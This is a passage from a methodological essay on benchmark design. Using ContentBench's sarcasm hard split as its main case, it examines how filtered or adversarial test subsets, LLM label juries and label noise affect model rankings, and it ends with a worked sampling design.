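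Haman gives a second example, about gestures in hybrid meetings, and the project's website, ContentBench's *Testing LLMs for Content Analysis*, has a third, about citrus scent in offices. All three open with delight at a paper, report a p-value between 0.047 and 0.049, and end by calling the work a "model" or a "masterclass". The writing prompt gave borderline p-values as one way to make a study weak. Three posts are not a representative sample, but if many of the 600 sarcastic posts follow this recipe, they provide less independent evidence than 600 unrelated posts would, as with the variants of each mathematics problem in Qiu's study. A model that had learned to connect borderline p-values with mockery could also do well on these posts but miss sarcasm about anything else.

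### What the hard split adds

Haman's full leaderboard gives each model's agreement over all 1,000 posts, $A$, and its recall on the hard split, $h$. The two splits are the same size, so $A$ is the average of the two scores, and agreement on the core split is

$$\text{core agreement} = 2A - h$$

| Model | Core split | Hard split | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
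| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| LongCat Flash Chat | 99.0% | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.8% | 91.6% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 91.8% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Devstral Small 2505 | 90.8% | 53.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 84.4% | 25.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8% | 0% | 39.4% |

GPT-5 Mini and LongCat Flash Chat each make 5 errors on the core split and have the same macro-F1, 0.990. On the hard split, GPT-5 Mini makes 5 errors and LongCat makes 29, a difference too large to be due to chance, however much their errors overlap. Further down the table, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Devstral Small 2505 are 1 point apart on the core split and 33 points apart on the hard split.

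The hard split can also reverse a ranking. Llama 3.3 70B beats Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the core split, with 11 errors against 20, but on the hard split it makes 42 errors and Flash Lite makes none. If Llama missed sarcasm at the same rate in both splits, about 8 of its 11 core errors were on sarcastic posts and about 3 were on the other 400 posts. Most or all of Flash Lite's 20 core errors were probably on those 400 posts. A researcher who wants to count sincere critiques might therefore prefer Llama, and one who studies mockery would choose Flash Lite.

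Despite its name, the hard split was only slightly harder for these 59 models than the sarcastic posts in the core split. The mean hard-split score on the leaderboard is 0.51, compared with 0.52 for sarcasm in the core split. The middle half of the models scored from 0.11 to 0.95 on the hard split and from 0.14 to 0.93 on sarcasm in the core split.

Filtering with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed little, probably because the model failed on most sarcastic posts. It matched 79.6% of the labels in the core split, making 102 errors. If it did as well as the average model on the other four labels, it made about 22 errors there and missed about 80 of the 100 sarcastic posts. At that rate, the filter would have discarded only one sarcastic candidate in five.

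So the hard split helps mainly by adding more sarcastic posts. LongCat made only five errors on the whole core split, so it must have identified at least 95 of the 100 sarcastic posts there, close to its 94.2% on the hard split. A hundred posts were too few to show reliably that LongCat is weaker than GPT-5 Mini on this label, but 500 more were enough. An unfiltered random sample of new sarcastic posts would probably have worked nearly as well.

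The larger sample is most useful in the middle of the range. On the hard split, 26 models score between 10% and 87%, where differences of ten points or more are common. Fourteen models score 6% or less, so the split shows only that they recognise almost no sarcasm of this kind. Ten models score between 90% and 98%, and the top nine all score at least 98.8%, with at most six errors each.

Five of those nine matched all 500 posts, so the hard split is even more saturated at the top than the core split. On the core split, the best model matched 498 posts and the fifth-best matched 495. These are the scores from the running example in earlier sections, where the saturation index was 0.94. On the hard split, the index can't be calculated, because the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and the standard error of that gap are both zero.

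The two filters make this result predictable. A post was included only if GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified it and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all classified it correctly. The second requirement limits how difficult a post can be, so any model that identifies sarcasm about as well as those three will score close to 100%. For posts like these, a user could reasonably choose among the nine leading models by price, which in September 2025 ranged from $1.18 to $5.10 per 50,000 posts.

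### A test with only one reference label

A program that labels every post "sarcastic critique" would get 100% on the hard split and 20% on the core split. Its combined agreement would be 60%, because sarcastic posts make up 600 of the 1,000, ahead of 25 of the 59 models, including GPT-4o-mini, which gets 84% of the core split right. A model that labelled all the non-sarcastic posts correctly but never recognised sarcasm would score only 40%, and eight real models score between 38% and 41%.

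Haman calls combined agreement a headline metric and adds macro-F1 and recall for each label on the core split, and sarcasm recall on the hard split. These added metrics are more useful than the combined score, but a model can get high recall on the hard split either by recognising sarcasm well or by using the label freely.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates these two qualities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to when language models act. The theory treats each post as giving the model some amount of evidence for sarcasm, and the model answers "sarcastic" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence from sarcastic posts and from other posts, in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two.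 Let $H$ be the hit rate, which is the same as recall on sarcasm, and $FA$ the false-alarm rate, the share of other posts that the model calls sarcastic. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A negative $c$ means the model leans towards answering "sarcastic", and a positive $c$ means it leans away from that answer. The table shows three imaginary models.

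| Model | Recall on sarcasm | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 2% | 4.1 | 0 |
| Y | 98% | 30% | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| Z | 70% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.3 |

On a hard split that contains only sarcastic posts, X and Y tie and Z is far behind. But Z is better than Y at telling sarcastic posts from others, and scores lower only because it needs more evidence before it uses the label. The program that always answers "sarcastic" has hit and false-alarm rates of 100%, so it has no sensitivity at all. (Since $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust such rates slightly before they apply the formulas.)

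Results on ContentBench's core split show that none of the five models with perfect hard-split scores got them by labeling posts sarcastic indiscriminately. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made 20 errors on the core split, so it called at most 20 of the 400 posts with other labels sarcastic, a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. For the other four models, the upper limits range from 0.5% to 4%.

Much smaller differences in false alarms can still affect comparisons. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which measures how well models refuse unsafe requests, gives the hit rate that a model with a fixed sensitivity reaches at any false-alarm rate:

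$$H = \Phi\left[z(FA) + d'\right]$$

where $\Phi$ reverses $z$. Suppose that two of Llama 3.3 70B's 11 core errors were false alarms, a rate of 0.5%. With its recall of 91.6% on the hard split, that gives a $d'$ of about 3.95. If the same model lowered its threshold until its false-alarm rate was 5%, the most that Flash Lite's could be, its recall would rise to about 99%. Most of the gap of 8.4 points between the two models could therefore come from a different threshold, with little difference in how well they recognise sarcasm. The leaderboard doesn't list false alarms, so this remains a possibility.

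The prompt can also move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that a system prompt, the standing instruction a model gets before a conversation, mainly changed how readily models refused. If the same holds for sarcasm, rewording the definition could change scores on the hard split by many points without making the models better or worse at the task.

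High recall with many false alarms was common in older models. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that GPT-4V, a model from 2023, found 96.5% of the sarcastic posts in a test on posts that combine text and an image. That recall would look excellent on a hard split, but the model's precision was 59.4%. Together with its accuracy of 71.0%, these figures imply that it labeled about 47% of the non-sarcastic posts as sarcastic. In *SarcasmBench* (2024), the small model ChatGLM3-6B had a recall of 86.8% and a precision of 18.5% on one dataset.

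The problem persists. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested models on spoken sarcasm in English and Mandarin, and found that adding the audio produced more false alarms without more hits. The models seemed to associate sarcasm with a raised pitch and irregular pauses, and changing only those two features pushed the false-alarm rate as high as 60%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed the same pattern. On a test of only sarcastic recordings, the audio would have appeared to make no difference, even though it made the models worse. *SarcasTraps* (2026) found a similar tendency toward false alarms when models looked for hate speech in sarcastic Turkish posts. GPT-4.1 found 82% of the hateful posts, but also flagged many that were not hateful.

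False alarms lower precision more in real data, where sarcasm is much rarer than in ContentBench. In the Bengali comments that Pramanik and colleagues studied, people marked 7% as sarcastic. A model that caught every sarcastic comment but also flagged 5% of the sincere ones would have a precision of about 60%, so two in five of the comments it flagged would be sincere. A hard split could also measure false alarms if it included sincere posts that closely resemble the sarcastic ones.

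### Three models as the jury

Posts entered the ContentBench dataset only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on the label. Each of the three would therefore score 100%, according to ContentBench's website. Because those scores would be meaningless, Haman didn't include the three models among the 59. It is harder to judge how far to trust the labels when scoring other models.

Two of the three jurors, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the posts. Haman answers that no single model could determine a label, since a post was discarded if its writer and another juror disagreed about it. This protects against one model's mistakes but not against mistakes that all three share.

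Shared mistakes are common among strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known solutions. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation $\rho$ between their errors was 0.56. By the same approximation as for related test items, $n$ judges are then worth

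$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

independent judges. Unanimity among three such models is thus much weaker evidence than three separate opinions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often a unanimous panel of models is wrong. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The models all agreed on 319 items, and their label matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%.

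The share of wrong labels in ContentBench is probably much lower than 9%. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, while Haman's posts were easy enough for the jury to agree on 96.5% of the core candidates. The core split also had a check that Kohli's panel lacked, because the writing prompt fixed the intended label before the jury saw the post. A wrong label would survive only if all three jurors made the same mistake as the writer.

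Haman's check of all 1,000 posts provides less support for the labels than it seems to. Haman saw each post together with its label, and sarcasm is easier to find when the reader has been told to expect it. The paper cites an experiment in which people changed their labels on subjective tasks after seeing a model's suggestions. Coding the posts without seeing the labels would have been a stronger test. Haman says that the check is no substitute for measuring agreement between human coders.

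The jury may also favour related models. Google models took the first four places on the leaderboard and an OpenAI model took the fifth. Google and OpenAI also made the models that wrote the posts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from one provider as between models from different providers, so the evidence that sharing a developer matters is mixed.

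ContentBench's results show that a model related to a juror can still score badly. GPT-5 Nano and Google's Gemma 3 4B both had relatives on the jury, but they found only 4.6% and 1% of the sarcastic posts in the hard split. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had no relative on the jury, found them all. A family effect could still determine the order of the top five models, where neighbouring models differ by two posts in 1,000.

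### Whether people would agree

Haman defends the unanimity rule by comparing it with usual practice. In a typical study, a few coders label a shared sample to show that they agree, and then one person codes each remaining text, usually without recording reasons. When a model's answer differs from such a label, nobody can tell which is right. Haman also cites a simulation study that found imperfect human labels can easily lead to wrong conclusions about a classifier. If every post in the benchmark is clear, a disagreement is more likely to be the model's mistake.

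This defence works well for the weaker models. No plausible number of bad labels could explain why Devstral Small 2505 missed 234 of the 500 posts in the hard split. The defence is less convincing for the top models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview disagreed with the jury on two posts in 1,000, and careful readers may also dispute the jury's labels on those posts. When a model reads a post's sarcasm more accurately than the jury did, the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

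People often disagree about sarcasm. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, to rate 25 sentences from 1 (not sarcastic) to 5 (overly sarcastic). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.25. When the same people rated the sentiment of another 25 sentences, it was 0.95. In August 2024, the researchers gave the same sentences to seven models, one of them with two prompts. The models had the same alphas as the people on both tasks. Some models' ratings were also inconsistent over time. When GPT-4 rated the sentences on three consecutive days, the reliability of its ratings across days was 0.99 for sentiment but 0.30 for sarcasm.

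Part of the difference between the alphas of 0.25 for sarcasm and 0.95 for sentiment comes from the choice of sentences. As in the kappa paradox, alpha is lower when all the ratings are similar. The human sarcasm ratings had a standard deviation of 1.07, against 1.60 for sentiment. If these figures describe individual ratings, the same amount of disagreement about sarcasm would have given an alpha of roughly 0.66 if the ratings had varied as widely as those for sentiment. That is still well below 0.95, so the raters did disagree more about sarcasm.

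These results don't show that people would disagree about ContentBench's posts. Bojić and colleagues asked how sarcastic a sentence is, which is harder to judge than whether it is sarcastic. Their sentences were also short and had no context. "You've really outdone yourself this time" can be sincere or sarcastic, depending on what happened before, whereas a ContentBench post includes the weak result that reveals the sarcasm.

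Even so, a person might sincerely praise the mindfulness trial. Researchers and their admirers sometimes celebrate tiny effects, and someone with little training in statistics might not see a problem with a gain of 0.8 points. In real posts, the same words could be sarcastic or sincere, and a model that always labeled them sarcastic would sometimes be wrong. ContentBench avoids this uncertainty because its posts have no real authors. Haman lists human reference labels as a goal for future parts of the benchmark, and the website has a 100-post quiz that researchers can give to their own coders.

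### Newer models

In May 2026, ContentBench's website still listed September 2025 as the testing period. Later work has compared newer models on other tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), for example, tests 19 language models, including some from the GPT-5.6 family, on 18 older classification tasks from social science.

We would learn little from new results for the strongest models, because the best cheap model of 2025 got only two posts in 1,000 wrong. Small models that run on an ordinary computer have much more room to improve. Llama 3.2 3B, Haman's example of such a model, scored 76% on the core split and 4% on the hard one, and Haman calls closing this gap a priority. The hard split could measure small models' progress for some time, if someone also counts the false alarms.

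A high score on ContentBench is a poor guide to how well a model will do on other labels. GPT-5 Mini agreed with the jury on 99.0% of the posts, but in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) it matched human hate-speech labels on 86.4% of about 7,800 texts. Some of the difference must come from the human labels, since people disagree about hate speech and nobody had removed the disputed texts. But the model also labeled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and made the opposite error on only 270. A test made up entirely of hateful texts would have missed those 748 errors.

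## Ways of building a hard split

ContentBench's filter made its hard split only slightly harder than ordinary sarcastic posts. The split also can't measure false alarms, because all its items have the same reference label. Other methods avoid at least one of these problems. Researchers can filter a dataset more thoroughly, pay people to write items that a model gets wrong, pair hard items with lookalikes that have a different label, collect items on which strong models disagree, or write new items for a label that they know models often get wrong.

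Much of the early work used natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies pairs of sentences. The label is entailment if the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradiction if it contradicts the first, and neutral if it does neither.

### Filtering an existing dataset

SNLI is a dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers had left clues in the wording. They often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping" for contradictions, replaced "dog" with "animal" for entailments, and added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", for neutral hypotheses. A simple word-based classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled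 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label, even though the correct label depends on the premise.

The hard subset of SNLI consists of the items that a classifier got wrong when it was given only the hypothesis, without the premise. The best of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5% on the full test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

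This approach requires a guess about where the clues are, in this case in the hypothesis. An algorithm called AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, filters a dataset without one. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it in full:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for this.
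2. Use the trained model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents the features the model has learned to detect.
3. Split the items at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part, and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with $m$ different random splits.
4. Calculate a predictability score for each item $i$:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for item } i}{\text{number of all predictions for item } i}$$

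5. Remove the $k$ items with the highest scores, but only if their scores reach a threshold $\tau$.
6. Return to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than $k$ items reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models judge the order of events, used a one-pass version with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. If ten of the classifiers predict an item's label and nine are right, the item scores 0.9 and the filter removes it.

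Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with features from RoBERTa, a leading model at the time. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The training data had also shrunk to 92,000 items, but training on a random 92,000 lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, so the filter caused most of the drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had either removed many items that were easy for people too or kept many with doubtful labels. When AFLite used features from a much weaker model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% and people scored 82.3%.

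Filtering can also replace one clue with another. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a filter removes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. AFLite partly avoids this problem by training new classifiers after each removal, which can detect clues that the previous round created. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%, almost ten points more than after the full procedure. Even with repeated filtering, though, a benchmark can lose easy items that test an important part of understanding language, such as knowing that a dog is an animal.

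The hard subset of SNLI is no longer very hard. By 2019, the best score on it was 84.7%. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) similarly divides MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, into easy and hard items. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of 6.2 points. In 2018, the gap for the best model on MultiNLI was over 23 points.

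### Writing items against a live model

Researchers can pay people to write examples that a model gets wrong, instead of searching a dataset for them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. The model answered immediately, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model was correct, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third broke ties.

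After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new items and used it in the next round. The share of hypotheses that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. A confirmed error took almost five minutes of work on average, so 1,000 would take nearly 80 hours. The test sets from the three rounds have 3,200 items in total.

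*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a web platform that collects items in this way for several tasks, in repeated rounds against the best models available. *VAULT* (2025) automates the work by having one language model write the hypotheses and three others check them. It targeted a RoBERTa model with only 125 million parameters, so the study doesn't show that the method finds failures in leading models.

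The main weakness of having workers write items against a model is that they learn to exploit that particular model. The RoBERTa models they wrote against in round two scored 19.3% on that round's test set, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, an older model with slightly less training data, scored 32.6%, which is about chance. A leaderboard would have ranked BERT first, although a chance-level score doesn't show that it was better, and RoBERTa led by more than four points on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues reply that workers can write against a group of different models as easily as against one, but the groups used in rounds two and three contained only RoBERTa models.

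Adversarial NLI is still difficult for some current models. In tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% over the three rounds, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. They tested Grok on a smaller sample, and it was the only model that reasoned before answering. In the original check of the labels, an expert flagged only 3 to 4% of a sample from each round as doubtful, so if that check was sound, doubtful labels explain little of the shortfall.

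Adversarial NLI items also seem to contain fewer clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the texts, which should make most of the questions unanswerable. The systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Difficulty still depends on the model. Grok scored 71.8% on MultiNLI and did better on Adversarial NLI.

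### Minimal pairs and functional tests

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed making small changes to existing test items, usually so that the correct label changes too (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, 2020). A model that relies on a superficial clue will tend to give both versions the same label and get one wrong.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 functional tests for hate speech classifiers, each aimed at one ability. They compiled the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, for example with slurs, threats or deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, such as those that quote hate speech to condemn it, or in which members of a group use a slur about themselves.

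Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 candidate statements. Röttger and colleagues dropped the 22 statements on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with all other statements from the same templates, which left 3,728. The table shows how two commercial moderation systems did on the remaining statements.

| System | Correct on 2,563 hateful statements | Correct on 1,165 harmless statements |
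|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 9.0% | 86.6% |

Perspective would have scored well on a hard split with only hateful statements, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless statements that resemble them. It correctly classified 96.4% of hateful statements that negate something positive, such as the claim that a group's lives do not matter, but only 3.8% of harmless statements that negate something hateful, such as the claim that no member of a group deserves to die.

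Pairs also allow a stricter score. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a test of misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English, reports pair consistency, the share of pairs in which a model labels both halves correctly. When the two halves have different labels, giving every text the same label yields 50% accuracy but zero pair consistency. Older types of classifier were 68 to 93% accurate on this test, but none exceeded 82% pair consistency. A strong language model with a suitable prompt reached the ceiling, so the test is already too easy to rank the best models.

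Functional tests cover only the weaknesses that their makers thought of. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a good score shows the absence of a particular weakness rather than general strength, and they recommend HateCheck as a supplement to tests on real posts. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when it is hateful, so the test avoids some of the hardest cases. Many of its items are also closely related. The 133 statements that negate something hateful seem to be about 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups, so the sample is effectively much smaller than 133.

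Some newer tests of this kind are far from saturated. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts the method to Southeast Asian languages. In Indonesian, OpenAI's o3 got 94% of the items right on one functional test and 24% on another. DeepSeek's model scored from 7% to 100%.

### Items on which strong models disagree

When two models label an item differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Researchers can therefore use disagreements to find difficult items before they have any reference labels, and pay people to label only those items.

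Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a hard split for accounting rules in *IFRS Compliance Verification*. Each item pairs a paragraph from a company's financial statements with a paragraph from the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The label says whether the company's text complies with the rule, does not comply, or falls outside it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 20,000 pairs and agreed on 11,161. Three junior analysts then labelled the pairs on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers, and two senior specialists reviewed difficult cases. They settled all but two pairs, leaving 8,837 items with human labels.

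| Labeller | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% |
| Always "not applicable" | 73.9% |

The last row follows from the mix of labels, since the analysts chose "not applicable" for 73.9% of the items. Gemini therefore agreed with the analysts no more often than a program that never reads the text, although its kappa of 0.28 is better than chance. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these items, compared with 15.8% for the analysts. Much of the disagreement probably came from GPT-4.1's overuse of that label rather than from difficult texts.

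The method also limits the scores of the models that selected the items. The three models disagreed on every item, so at most two of them can match the reference label on any one. Their average agreement with the reference labels therefore can't exceed 67%, and here it was 53%. These scores don't measure how well the three models would do on ordinary items. The set is better suited to comparing other models, and those comparisons would need results for each label as well as overall agreement.

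The labels may also be unreliable. On the 161 items that all three analysts labelled, pairs of analysts agreed 65.8% of the time (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39), and one analyst alone labelled most of the rest. Akasukpe and colleagues answer that they measured agreement on items where the models had already disagreed. The 161 items were also unusually hard, because they included all 44 items on which the models had given three different answers. Those 44 made up more than a quarter of the 161 items but only 0.5% of the whole set. The labels on the other items are probably better than the kappa suggests, but nobody has measured by how much.

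Nobody checked the 11,161 items on which all three models agreed, so a score on these items measures agreement with the models rather than accuracy. Checking a random sample of a few hundred would have shown how often all three gave the same wrong label.

### Writing new items for a weak label

When a test shows that models do poorly on one kind of item, researchers can write more items of that kind, as Vendrow and colleagues did for questions about the order of two events.

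*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares writing items to order with selection by failure, using language models that judge which of two answers is better. One hard subset consists of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of seven judges got wrong. Since the same judges then take the test, their low scores are partly a result of the selection. For the other subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro made existing items harder by adding a small flaw to the better answer and some correct statements to the worse one. This worked in 139 of 288 attempts. Fabricated facts make up 62% of the first subset and 28% of the second, in which four types of error have similar shares. Writing items to order thus lets researchers control what a hard split covers, instead of having it depend on the models' mistakes.

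Items selected or written to be hard may turn out to be easy. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 items that its makers selected by a written rule. On average, nine leading models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test, and one of them scored the same. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new inference items to find out whether models depend on clues in the wording. They had two models write some hypotheses without the best-known clues, and volunteers labelled these without seeing the intended label. All eight tested models still got 93 to 98% of these items right. This showed that the models don't need the clues, but the items would make a poor hard split. A small pilot on the models of interest would show whether items are too easy before anyone pays for hundreds of them.

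Writers may also produce many versions of the same idea, as the borderline p-values in ContentBench suggest. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* warns that experts tend to write about phenomena their field already studies. It accepts this bias in a diagnostic test for one kind of failure but not in a general benchmark. For a single weak label, the bias is tolerable if several people write the items and some items come from real texts.

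### How a filter can decide the ranking

Suppose that models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and that 40 of these errors are the same. Model C gets 150 wrong, including 30 of A's errors. If the hard split consists of the 100 items that A gets wrong, then A scores 0%, B scores 60% and C scores 70%. C makes half as many errors again as B but ranks above it, and A comes last although it is as good as B. For any model $M$ and filtering model $F$, the score on such a split is

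$$s_M = 1 - P(M \text{ is wrong} \mid F \text{ is wrong})$$

When a hard split is made of examples that one model, the filter, got wrong, another model's score on it depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. A model with unusual errors therefore does well even if it makes more of them. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* concludes that collecting examples that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Developers could even move a model up the leaderboard by training it to make different mistakes from the filter's.

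Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 models and four datasets. They adapted AFLite so that it learned only from training items and then removed easy items from the test set. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

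The ranking of the models changed from filter to filter. Some of this was probably noise, because scores on MultiNLI and SNLI were now close to the 33% expected from guessing, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On the other two datasets, where most scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise doesn't explain why almost every model fell several places, and none rose, when tested on items that its own pretrained version had filtered.

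Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models. In the example, the split could include every item that A or B gets wrong, 160 in all. A and B would then both score 37.5%. If C gets 50 of these items wrong, it would score 69%, because most of its own errors are still missing from the split. Filtering with a group is therefore fairer among the filtering models, but still puts them at a disadvantage to other models. It is safer to leave the filtering models out of the ranking, choose them from several developers, and check whether the ranking holds with a different filtering group.

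Filtering with a weaker model can also help. Le Bras and colleagues found that a much weaker filter still cut RoBERTa's accuracy by almost 14 points. Reporting the core split alongside the hard one lets readers see that A and B are equally good and that C is worse.

### How filtering collects wrong labels

A filter that keeps a model's failures also keeps the mislabelled items that the model read correctly. Let $w$ be the share of wrong reference labels and $e$ the model's error rate on correctly labelled items. If the model gives the true label on every mislabelled item, the share of its apparent failures that are really bad labels is

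$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)e} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34$$

for 1% wrong labels and a true error rate of 2%. About a third of the hard split would then be mislabelled, and its noise ceiling would be only 66%.

| True error rate | Apparent failures in 10,000 items | Share with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090 | 9% |
| 2% | 298 | 34% |
| 0.5% | about 150 | 67% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer real errors while the number of bad labels stays the same. Requiring several models to fail also makes it worse. If two models with a true error rate of 2% share half of their errors, about 99 real failures are left in 10,000 items, but all 100 wrong labels are still there. (The share is lower when models reproduce some of the wrong labels.)

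*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. About 11% of all images had wrong labels, but the share was 61% among images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. The figures for text will differ, but the same effect applies. In Adversarial NLI, the models contradicted the writer's label on 18.5% of hypotheses, but human checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors (9.5% of all hypotheses).

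Filtering tends to keep items with doubtful labels, even when those labels are not clearly wrong. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left items on which the original annotators had agreed less. Using several filters doesn't solve this, because every filter they tried had the same effect.

The best remedy is to have people relabel the selected items without seeing the old label or the models' answers. This is feasible because the filter leaves fewer items to read. In the example with a 2% error rate, they would read 298 items instead of 10,000. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also shows that the concentration of wrong labels is avoidable. In ImageNet-A, another set of images that models find difficult, only about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

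Using language models instead of people to check a hard split is risky. Two models that checked the labels in ImageNet-A missed most of the errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that 12 to 20 people had judged. It found that validating the pairs with language models made the test easier for language models.

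### A worked design for one weak label

Suppose a team wants to find sarcasm in customers' posts about software, and models seem to miss much of it in the team's core split of 1,000 random posts. About 7% of the posts are sarcastic, so the core split has only about 70 sarcastic posts.

The team first decides how small a difference it needs to detect, such as 85% versus 90% recall. For that difference, Miller's formula gives about 680 sarcastic posts per model if each model labels a separate sample. Both models will label the same posts, so roughly half that number should be enough, and the team aims for 400 sarcastic posts and 400 sincere ones.

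To find them, it collects 20,000 real posts, at most one per author, about 1,400 of which should be sarcastic. Five models from different developers label all the posts, and none of the five will appear in the ranking. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Answers of the five models | Posts | Sarcastic posts among them |
|---|---|---|
| All say "sarcastic" | 500 | 450 |
| They disagree | 2,500 | 550 |
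| All say "not sarcastic" | 17,000 | 400 |

The team ignores the first group because models already handle it well. One person reads all 2,500 posts in the second group and a random 2,000 from the third. At ten seconds per post, this takes 12 or 13 hours and finds about 600 sarcastic posts, around 47 of them from the third group. Without this random sample, the split would contain no sarcasm that all five models had missed. Each of the 47 represents 8.5 posts in the third group, so the team records which group each post came from in order to weight the results later.

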